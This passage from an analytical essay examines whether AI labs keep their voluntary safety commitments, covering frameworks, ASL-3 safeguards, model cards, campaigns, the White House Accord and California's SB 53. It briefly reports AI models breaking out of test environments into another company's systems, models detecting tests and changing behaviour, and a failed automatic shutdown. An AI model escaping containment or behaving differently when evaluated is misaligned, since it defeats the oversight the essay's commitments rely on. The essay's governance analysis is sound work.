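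The deadline seems to have had some effect. Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had all just published their first frameworks. Some of them might have published eventually without a deadline, but it is unlikely that all five would have done so within the same few weeks.

After the deadline passed, progress stopped. METR still listed twelve frameworks in December 2025, with the same six companies missing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment from the same month, also covers twelve. In mid-2026 Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). They were well over a year late and had suffered no obvious penalty.

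It is harder to say whether the companies that did publish are keeping the promise to halt. The index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do. The Seoul text contains no exception for competitors' actions, so a lab that carries on past its own limit because a rival has done so would seem to break that commitment.

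The labs have two possible defences. The first is that they said in Seoul that their approaches "may evolve", and promised only to explain any changes publicly, which Anthropic did. The second is that a lab could set its thresholds by the risk that its model *adds* to everyone else's, so that a rival's release makes it easier to stay below them. Each defence has some merit, but together they leave little of the original promise. The question has been more pressing since November 2026, when Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research.

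### Anthropic activates its level 3 safeguards

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 protections, the first time it had used them. This is the clearest case of a capability trigger taking effect, although Anthropic never established that the model had the dangerous ability. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections, and that it might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't.

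The policy's wording made this possible, because the stronger standard applied both to models that reached a threshold and to models that Anthropic had not yet determined were far enough below it. Anthropic described its decision as proactive, but on a strict reading of the policy it had little choice, since it could no longer rule the ability out. If the policy had applied only to proven dangers, the company could have released Opus 4 with its ordinary safeguards and kept testing.

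Some of the safeguards were visible to users. Anthropic added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are meant to block long, step-by-step help and the "universal jailbreaks" that could extract it repeatedly, not single facts that anyone can look up. The company also began paying people to find ways around the classifiers, so outsiders could test this half of the promise themselves.

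The other half was security for the weights. Anthropic listed more than 100 controls, none of which outsiders can test. The controls include a rule that two people must approve access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief who can copy them only slowly is more likely to be caught.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard in what it called a minor revision to a footnote. The old version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

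The change may not have been minor. The new text defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has, or could get, lasting access to systems that process the weights. The company didn't say how many employees that covers, but at an AI lab it could be a large part of the technical staff. The standard is still meant to stop criminal hackers, but they often get in by taking over an employee's account.

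Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that the danger that triggered ASL-3 was a novice getting help with a weapon, and that a novice is more likely to misuse the public product than to obtain stolen weights. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because thieves could take the model for other reasons and then pass it around. If the argument was sound, Anthropic could have made it months earlier, when no launch depended on it.

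The public documents don't show whether Anthropic met its old security standard when it decided that Opus 4 needed ASL-3. If it made that decision before 14 May and its security met only the narrower standard, it was briefly in breach, unless it had taken temporary measures that the policy allowed. If its security already met the old standard, it was never in breach. Outsiders can't tell which is true because they don't know when Anthropic made the decision or exactly what protections it had in place.

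In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 before releasing an ASL-3 model such as Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force in May 2025 still contained no public definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the company had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. That is a fair answer about which text applied. However, Obsolete found that the main version history didn't explicitly mention the removal of the promise, so a reader who relied on it would have had to compare the old and new policies to notice the change.

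### OpenAI's first High rating for biology

Two months later, OpenAI faced a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report released with the model on 17 July, states that OpenAI treated the model as High capability in biology and chemistry under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had never done this for a launch before.

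Like Anthropic, OpenAI acted without "definitive evidence" that its model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, the ability described in its threshold. The model answered four of ten very hard biology questions correctly, compared with 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*. Ten questions can't establish much, but OpenAI could no longer confidently say that the model lacked this ability.

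The safeguards included training the model to refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon and sending suspicious requests to experts for review. An OpenAI staff member quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without such measures. That August, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5, its next main model, the same way.

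OpenAI's framework also calls for stronger security at the High level. The forum post *ChatGPT Agent* points out that OpenAI didn't say whether it had these controls in place, and argues that the standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim that it did. Outsiders can therefore see that OpenAI kept the part of its promise that concerns users, but can't tell whether it kept the rest. Wang and colleagues had found the same pattern across the industry, with weight security ranked last.

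### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led it. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the effort. The promise did not depend on a future event, but unlike almost every other promise by a lab, it contained a number.

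Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Later that month *Fortune* reported, citing about half a dozen people who knew its work, that the team had never received anything close to 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

According to the same report, nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant a fifth of the computing power every year, or 5 percent a year for four years, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount at a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power tripled every year, that amount would be less than 7 percent of the total a year later, and about 2 percent the year after that.

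OpenAI could therefore have met a generous reading of the pledge fairly easily, and the reports suggest that it didn't do even that. The evidence is one-sided, since it comes from unnamed people and a departing team leader, and OpenAI never published the figures that would confirm or refute it. The four years haven't run out, but the team that was to use the computing power no longer exists. It is reasonable to count this promise as broken, though with less certainty than when a promised document is missing.

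Outsiders can check a numerical promise only if they can see what the lab is counting. OpenAI could have reported every quarter how much computing power the team used without revealing anything about its research.

### Newer assessments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigned in 2023 for a pause in AI development, published its latest index in July 2026. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind came next. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

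These grades cover safety practices in general, so a company could get a poor one without having promised anything. Alibaba and DeepSeek, for example, never signed the Seoul commitments. The reviewers did judge promises in one place, and they were harsh. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Given the institute's own history with pauses, it isn't surprising that it counts this as a serious failing, but anyone can read the changes it describes in the companies' published texts.

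The index also shows how much checking still depends on the companies. It lists Anthropic's framework as "substantially implemented" based on Anthropic's answer to a questionnaire. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI told the institute that outside testing of one model ended only after the model had been widely used inside the company. This doesn't clearly violate the Seoul commitments, which call for outside evaluations only "as appropriate", but the testers were too late to affect the first decision to use the model.

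METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports were more thorough, but METR was checking the company's conclusions about risk, not whether it had kept each of its commitments. No outside body appears to have checked each of a lab's commitments and published the full results.

Even thorough audits may become less informative. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that recent models can detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour, and argues that full access to the weights and training records doesn't solve this. If a commitment depends on what a model does in tests, a lab might honestly but wrongly report that the trigger hasn't occurred.

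### Which promises were kept?

The table sorts the main cases into four outcomes. Some promises appear twice because a lab kept one part and outsiders can't see whether it kept the other.

| Outcome | Promise | What the wording specified |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Anthropic's level 3 filters against weapons misuse (2025) | A trigger that included uncertainty; safeguards that users can test |
| Kept | OpenAI's misuse safeguards at High for biology (2025) | A named threshold; safeguards that users can test |
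| Kept | Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | A public document for each clearly more capable model |
| Kept, at least in form | Seoul frameworks from twelve companies | A public document and a date |
| Kept after amendment | Anthropic's level 3 security (2025) | A standard that the company could redefine |
| Kept after amendment | Anthropic's release of an ASL-3 model (2025) | A condition, defining ASL-4, that it had removed in 2024 |
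| Missed | Seoul frameworks from Mistral, Z.ai and others | A public document and a date |
| Missed, according to press reports | OpenAI's 20 percent for Superalignment (2023) | A number, with no method of counting and no reporting |
| Impossible to check | OpenAI's security controls at High (2025) | A general standard and no duty to report |
| Impossible to check | Much of the White House list, such as "advancing privacy" | An aim without a test of success |
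| Impossible to check so far | The Seoul promise to halt | A limit that each company sets and judges for itself |

When a commitment calls for a public document by a set date, anyone can see which labs failed to deliver, but this doesn't guarantee that labs will comply. The same sentence in the Seoul text led to twelve frameworks and several failures. Google drew complaints in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro before its safety report, because anyone could see that the report was missing.

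Labs amended promises when they controlled the definitions and keeping the promises was about to become a burden. Anthropic changed its insider rule in the week before a launch and removed its pause pledge as its models approached a threshold. Wildeford describes a similar history at Google. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and a complex geopolitical landscape. Anthropic appears often in this group partly because it promises more than most labs and publishes old versions of its commitments.

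The promises that nobody can check are mostly about security or good intentions. Labs have a legitimate reason to keep security details secret, but they could still let an outside auditor inspect those details and publish only a verdict. Anthropic does this in part when it commissions reviews of its procedures.

### How much can a few cases show?

Another possible explanation for this pattern is that labs keep cheap promises and drop expensive ones, whatever the wording. Publishing a framework takes a few people a few months, and filters on a narrow range of weapons questions annoy few customers, but a fifth of a lab's computing power is worth a great deal of money.

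Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's demands in 2026 counts against this, because the company kept an expensive promise. But that is one case at one company, and it involved a principle its chief executive felt strongly about.

The sample is also biased. Outsiders learn that a capability trigger has occurred when a lab announces it, and a lab that announces it has usually prepared the safeguards. If another lab's model crossed a threshold in the same months but the lab decided it hadn't, nobody would have recorded a broken promise. The two biology cases are therefore weak evidence about how labs behave when a trigger is inconvenient.

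These two cases would be weak evidence even without this bias. If labs kept only half of such promises and the cases were independent, both would still turn out well a quarter of the time. But the cases were hardly independent, since they came within two months of each other, concerned the same danger, and involved rivals who watch each other closely. In both, the lab could meet its commitment and still release the model.

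There is still no well-documented case of a lab holding back a finished, profitable model for months because a rule it had published years earlier left it no other choice. OpenAI's costly pauses in 2026 don't qualify, because no published promise clearly required them. The record supports modest conclusions about documents, dates and filters, but almost none about whether a lab would keep a promise to stop.

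## How can people without legal power get a commitment from a lab?

No law required labs to make most of the promises described so far. Lab staff wrote some on their own initiative, and researchers, campaigners and officials pressed for others. People who can't fine a lab or change the law can still affect things it cares about, such as its reputation, staff and sales. But they need to ask for something specific enough that the lab must either promise it or visibly decline.

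### Writing a demand that a lab can answer

If a campaigner tells a lab to take safety seriously, the lab can reply that it already does, and nobody learns anything. AI Lab Watch's list of good commitments that no lab had made is a better starting point. One was to stop deploying a model once it has "demonstrably tried to escape". The table makes the vague demand more precise one step at a time, using invented wording.

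| Demand | What the new wording supplies | How the lab could still get around it |
|---|---|---|
| "Take safety seriously." | Nothing that anyone can check | Reply that it already does |
| "If a model tries to escape, stop using it." | A trigger and an action | Decide that the model wasn't really trying |
| "If a model gets out of a closed test environment and reaches the internet or another organisation's systems, stop all use of it within 24 hours." | A trigger that outsiders may notice, and a time limit | Stop for an hour and restart |
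| "Keep it switched off until an outside evaluator, whom we both name now, confirms that you have closed the gap." | A judge | Leave the letter unanswered |
| "Publish this promise, or your reasons for refusing it, by 1 March 2027." | A date | Only by refusing or staying silent, and everyone can see either |

The "if" and the "then" follow Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The date and the judge make it harder for the lab to delay its answer or assess its own work.

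The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows what this promise would have required. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, so people outside the lab knew about the trigger first. The two models involved were an unreleased prototype, which OpenAI says it deactivated, encrypted and put out of its researchers' reach, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. The promise would have obliged OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol too, at much greater expense.

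A lab may reasonably object, for example, that hospitals relying on the model could need more than 24 hours to switch to another. It can offer 72 hours instead, or an exception for certain customers, and the two sides are at least negotiating the terms of a promise. The campaigner should find a willing evaluator before writing to the lab, because otherwise the lab can truthfully reply that nobody has agreed to act as judge.

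### Direct questions

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on frontier AI development. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called in *Time* for an indefinite moratorium. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had still not responded publicly to either call when a group of AI safety advocates posted *Request to AGI organizations* on an online forum. The group asked each lab to form a view on a pause and publish it.

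The advocates supplied sample answers. A lab might say that it "would support a pause under X conditions with Y implementation details", or that it would pause if a particular rival agreed to certain conditions. The advocates accepted that silence is sometimes the best strategy, but asked any lab that chose it to say so and to give a date for its next update. This left labs with few good excuses for not replying.

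None of the three appears to have answered the request directly. Ignoring it did them little harm beyond losing some goodwill among forum readers. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published six months later, did set conditions for a pause, but private persuasion probably influenced that more than the forum post did. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he had spent much of the previous few months helping efforts to get companies to adopt such policies, and he says in the Carnegie primer that he worked mainly through private discussions. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. Few outsiders have that kind of access, and the public can't tell what an insider asked for or conceded.

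Asking a question too early can also be a mistake, because a lab worried about its investors may publish a defensive answer and then feel obliged to stand by it.

### Scorecards and trackers

A lab that ignores a scorecard risks ranking below its rivals. Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, combined a scorecard with direct questions in the spring of 2024. He asked Meta whether any level of danger would make it stop releasing model weights. He asked Anthropic whether it still felt bound by any statements about deployment it had made outside its Responsible Scaling Policy, especially about not advancing the frontier.

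Stein-Perlman gave the labs a week to answer his questions and admits he didn't try hard to get answers. One person replied, in a personal capacity, without answering any of them. After he published the questions, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections and clarified a couple of the company's policies, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45 to 48. No other lab had sent substantive corrections by then, and most of his questions for Anthropic remained open.

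Here the scorecard almost certainly caused the response, because Hatfield-Dodds was correcting the scorecard itself. But Anthropic supplied information and made no new promise. Its score rose because Stein-Perlman had a better description of the company, not because the company had become safer.

Some of the silence may have had an innocent explanation. One reader thought it would be a terrible idea for Anthropic to say in writing what it owed its investors without consulting its lawyers first. Meta did eventually describe when it would hold back a model, in its February 2025 framework. But it had already promised governments in Seoul to publish a framework that month, and that promise is a much more likely reason than a question from a website.

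Trackers that check existing promises give critics a firmer basis for criticism, because the company has already accepted the standard. But some companies ignored the Seoul deadline, which suggests that being publicly listed as a defaulter doesn't hurt much.

### The missing report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented complaint is about Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which developers describe a model and its safety tests. Transformer soon called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and accused Google of breaking its promises to the US government. Fortune (2025) made a similar accusation in April, citing Google's 2023 pledge at the White House to publish reports on major new models. A company accused of this could lose the trust of officials who had accepted its promises in place of regulation.

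Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, said the release was "experimental". Doshi said Google had already run safety tests and would publish a model card when the model was ready for its full launch. But TIME points out that Google had just made the model available to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 16 April, 22 days after releasing the model. An AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome" (Kahn and Nolan, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, 2025). On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with results from specific tests. Google concluded that the model had improved significantly in areas such as hacking but was not yet dangerous. It also mentioned outside testers this time, but didn't name them.

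PauseAI, an activist group, kept the complaint going. It organised a protest outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on 30 June and expected more than 100 people to attend. PauseAI (2025) said its ultimate goal was a moratorium on frontier AI, but for now it wanted Google to "honour the promises they've already made". Its volunteers then emailed their members of parliament, and on 29 August the group published an open letter to Demis Hassabis from about 60 British parliamentarians. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63 parliamentarians, including a former defence secretary and two bishops.

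The parliamentarians demanded that Google accept that a model is deployed once the public can use it, publish a timeline for releasing future safety reports, and state for every model which governments and outside groups tested it and when. These demands are much easier to answer than a request for more transparency, and the third applies each time Google releases a model.

Whether Google had broken its word is less clear than the letter suggests. In Seoul, companies promised to report publicly on their models but set no deadline, so a report that arrived three weeks late met the wording. The delay still defeated much of the report's purpose, because the public was already using the model. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* accordingly accuses Google of violating only the "spirit" of its promise to assess risks before deployment. Its other charge is stronger, because signatories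 had promised to explain how governments were involved in their testing, "if at all", and Google had not answered when *Fortune* asked directly about the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models.

Google replied to the letter that it was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". It also told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and three companies, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But UK AISI had received the model only after its release. A reader of Google's general statement could easily have assumed that UK AISI received it before release, so the demand for exact testing dates was a good one.

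Google does not appear to have adopted the parliamentarians' definition of deployment or published a timeline, but its practice did improve. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published safety results at the same time, as a reader noted in a comment on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter. The reader was disappointed that Google still didn't name its testers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes outside groups' findings on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without naming the groups, and discloses that they tested a slightly earlier version of the model. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers of Gemini 3 and announced that it was expanding its partnership with the institute.

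The complaints probably didn't cause the first model card, which Google had said it would publish and which came out with the next version of the model. They are more likely to have prompted the longer document, which appeared 12 days after the "meager" card and supplied some of what critics had found missing. Their clearest effect is the list of testers. Google had ignored an earlier press inquiry about whether governments had received the model, but it answered when TIME was about to report that dozens of legislators were accusing it of a breach.

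It is harder to tell why Google published its Gemini 3 report promptly. The complaints may have helped, but Google had other reasons to have its paperwork ready on time. It had revised its safety framework in September, and the European Union had begun applying rules to general-purpose AI models in August.

### Hunger strikes

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. A few days later Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began another outside Google DeepMind in London. A hunger strike attracts reporters, and employees have to walk past the striker on their way to work, though it does the company no direct financial harm.

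In Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025), Trazzi said he wanted Hassabis to say he would release no more frontier models if the other frontier labs also stopped. He argued that if enough leaders said this publicly, their statements would add up to a coordinated pause. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that both hunger strikers were asking for a halt to development, rather than release, if other companies did the same.

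The difference matters because a lab that stopped releasing models could still train more powerful ones and use them to speed up its own research. Trazzi's demand had a trigger and an action, but it didn't specify which labs had to stop, who would confirm that they had, or when Hassabis should reply. Google could have asked whether Chinese labs counted, and the answer might have decided whether the promise could ever take effect.

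The demand was still reasonable, and hard to refuse politely, because Google would have had to stop only if its rivals did too. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic immediately responded to Business Insider. Hassabis does not appear to have made the promise since, but he has moved towards it. In July 2026 Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, included him among the AI leaders who had "publicly supported the ability to slow down", and in September he gave general support to Amodei's call to pace development.

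There is little reason to credit the strike with this. Chan's remark came ten months after the strike, and in that time AI models became far more capable and two of them broke into another company. Some people who shared the strikers' fears had doubted from the start that large companies would give in to a few outsiders. But Trazzi got several newspapers to print a conditional commitment that most readers had probably never considered, and other campaigners can use it.

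### The employees' statement

Labs have more reason to listen to their staff, because good AI researchers are hard to replace. In the clearest case of pressure producing a major commitment, Google made a promise on weapons and surveillance after its employees protested in 2018. Google later removed that promise.

In July 2026, employees of rival labs jointly warned in *Pacing the Frontier* that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people signed within a day or so, and the number later reached 1,386. By contrast, when *Request to AGI organizations* appeared in 2023, seven research staff at DeepMind and probably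 none at OpenAI or Anthropic had signed the call for a six-month moratorium.

The two numbers measure support for different things. The 2023 letter called for labs to stop work, while the 2026 statement did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

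The signatories wrote that they had addressed a government because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. If they are right, petitioning a single employer would at best get that company to slow down alone, which a rival could exploit. A government could also help verify that every company was slowing down at the same time.

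Another, simpler explanation is that the statement was less an attempt to pressure the labs than a joint appeal by the labs and their staff. The signatories included Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. People in these positions hardly need to petition their employers. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

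At least one signatory, John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted more from the companies. He wrote that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, "even before the USG gets involved". Employees could have turned this into a demand with a deadline, for example that each lab publish within 90 days the conditions under which it would join a slowdown. Any lab would have found a demand with more than a thousand signatures awkward to ignore.

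The statement probably made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down, and Amodei borrowed its language for his September essay. But the employees were adding to a movement that had other causes. Their statement appeared one week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which Altman said was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and Anthropic had already called in June for a mechanism that could pause AI development worldwide. That autumn, the labs' leaders mostly offered support for rules that governments had not yet written.

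### Investors and customers

Shareholders can propose resolutions at a company's annual meeting. In February 2024, 37.5 percent of the votes at Apple supported a proposal from the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. The proposal failed, though this was a high share for one that management opposed. Apple signed the White House commitments five months later, but the vote may have had little to do with it, because Apple's largest rivals had already signed. Apple later got the lowest score when Wang and colleagues checked how well companies had complied.

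Winning a majority is harder still at Alphabet, which owns Google, and at Meta, because their founders hold shares with extra votes. Shareholders also tend to ask for reports, which can help people judge a company's promises but don't commit it to act when a dangerous AI model appears. Investors who want an advance commitment could follow the model demand and include a trigger, an action, a judge and a date.

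A large customer has a more direct threat, since it can buy from someone else. A bank could refuse to sign a contract unless the lab promised to tell it within a day about any escape or theft of weights. An insurer could charge a lab more if no outsider had reviewed its safeguards. There is no well-known case of a customer or insurer obtaining a frontier lab's commitment on catastrophic risk in this way. In the most prominent use of a customer's power, the Pentagon instead tried to make Anthropic drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

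That episode suggests that customers may not want stricter promises. Most buyers would suffer only a tiny share of the harm from a catastrophe, but they bear all the inconvenience when their supplier withdraws a model. They have much more reason to demand promises about incidents that would affect them directly, such as data theft or sudden loss of service.

### Does pressure punish the wrong labs?

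All these methods may put the most pressure on the labs that respond. Google got a letter from 60 parliamentarians, though it was far from the only offender in 2025. TIME noted that xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, and that OpenAI had released its Deep Research tool 22 days before the safety report, the same delay as Google's. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) adds that Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's.

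Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, told TIME that his group was concerned about the other cases too, but had chosen Google because DeepMind is based in London. British legislators have more influence over a company based in their country. Google also had a better reputation for safety than xAI or Meta, so its lapse was more newsworthy and it had more to lose. Campaigners have to target labs where pressure can work, but if they only ever criticise the more careful ones, the public may come to think that those labs are the worst.

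Pressure can also reward vague wording. A lab can raise its score by publishing a policy full of phrases like "appropriate safeguards", and a lab with better practices and less paperwork may rank below it. A lab can more easily avoid a commitment by saying it doesn't apply, as OpenAI did when it decided not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". Critics who praise a company for having a policy should therefore check what would trigger it and who decides whether it has been triggered.

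The most serious objection is that labs will learn to promise less. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a lab expects a promise to bring 10 units of goodwill, but sees a 30 percent chance of breaking it and losing 50 units through criticism. The promise is worth 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5, so the lab does better by saying nothing. Karnofsky said he would have pushed for a less ambitious policy if he had known people would treat it as sacred, which suggests that lab staff do think like this.

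Critics can change the result by penalizing silence too. If a lab loses 5 by making the promise but 8 by refusing to promise anything, the promise is the better choice. Critics can publish a scorecard that gives zero for a missing commitment, or send a letter to every lab on the same day and say they will publish all the replies and list the labs that didn't reply.

The lab could still word its promise so that it's easy to keep. With only a 5 percent chance of failure and the same 10 in goodwill, it would come out 7.5 ahead. Critics therefore have to give less credit for easy promises and more for demanding ones. To give labs a reason to warn people early, critics could also be gentler with a lab that announces well in advance that it can't keep a promise, and explains why, than with one that waits until the launch.

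None of this helps much with a company that doesn't care what campaigners, legislators or its own researchers think of it. Miller drew a broader conclusion from the Gemini episode, telling TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and calling for regulation instead.

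## How can governments obtain commitments and make them binding?

A government can ask labs for promises, as campaigners do, but it can also fine them or withhold approvals they need. Asking is the quickest method but also the weakest, because a company that agrees can usually change its mind later without legal consequences.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after AI models from several labs had broken into outside systems, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the two-page document asks for:

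1. controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems
2. an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the controls again
4. an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved in the other three

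The automatic shutdown that failed at OpenAI that same month belongs to the first layer, and its failure shows what each layer is for. Under the Accord, an internal team should have tested it, an outside auditor should have assessed it, and the board committee should have made sure somebody repaired it. The internal team can test well only if it doesn't answer to the people whose work it checks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) therefore describes internal auditors who report directly to the board.

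The Accord has no capability trigger and no penalty. If an auditor finds a broken safeguard, the company is supposed to fix it, but none of the four layers requires the company to stop training or withdraw the model in the meantime.

The Accord also had no deadlines at first. On 3 December the White House published deadlines that the six companies had accepted, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

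| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a schedule for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and "aim" to convene independent directors who will check that the company is complying |

The dates will make it easier to catch a company that does nothing, as the Seoul deadline did. But a company that hires an auditor on 31 December will have kept that promise even if the audit takes years, because, as Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline. The word "aim" also makes the board meeting a goal rather than an obligation.

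A government that relies on invitations gets promises only from the companies that accept. Amazon and Microsoft both joined the first White House commitments in 2023 but are not among the six signatories.

The Accord states that its measures may eventually belong in laws or regulations. According to Basu, Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Lawmakers can copy practices from a voluntary agreement, as Karnofsky hoped they would from safety frameworks, but they can also use it as an excuse to delay legislation.

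Another federal arrangement was harder for outsiders to judge. To support an executive order of 2 June 2026, the administration drew up a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models but kept it confidential, so the public can't tell whether labs are following it. In September a coalition of advocates asked the president to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

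### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. A nonprofit controlled that arm, and state attorneys general in the United States are responsible for protecting charitable assets. Delaware's attorney general had authority because the nonprofit was incorporated there, and California's because OpenAI operates there. Either state could have gone to court to stop the restructuring, and investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on it.

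In October 2025 Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection, and California's, Rob Bonta, signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI. The main terms on safety and control were these:

- The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
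- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and can halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.
- OpenAI gives the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The committee can halt a release even if a model hasn't crossed a set threshold, so a lab can't avoid a halt by deciding that the model falls just short of one, which Karnofsky described as a temptation at Anthropic. But nothing requires the committee to use this power. When the restructuring took effect, every foundation director except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so most of the people supervising the company were also its directors.

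These terms have more legal force than a safety framework that a lab adopts on its own. If OpenAI stripped the committee of its power, Bonta could rely on the signed memorandum, and both attorneys general could use their authority over charities. The attorneys general would find it much harder to challenge an honest decision by the committee to release a model that later proved dangerous, because the terms specify who decides and what they may consider, but not how much risk is too much.

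The attorneys general also gave up most of their bargaining power when they let the restructuring go ahead. Officials can keep some of it by approving a request in stages or attaching duties that continue after approval, such as giving notice. Merger reviews and data-centre permits might offer similar opportunities, provided the law lets officials consider safety. A government can also use its bargaining power to press a lab to drop limits it has set, as the Pentagon tried to do with Anthropic.

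### Laws that hold a lab to its own framework

A law also covers companies that would never sign an accord. In September 2025, California passed the first American law on frontier AI safety, SB 53, a year after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). SB 53 builds on what labs were already doing. The legislature noted that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that some did not report enough.

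*California SB 53 September 2025* (archived by AGORA, 2025) requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it is large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased weights, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards.

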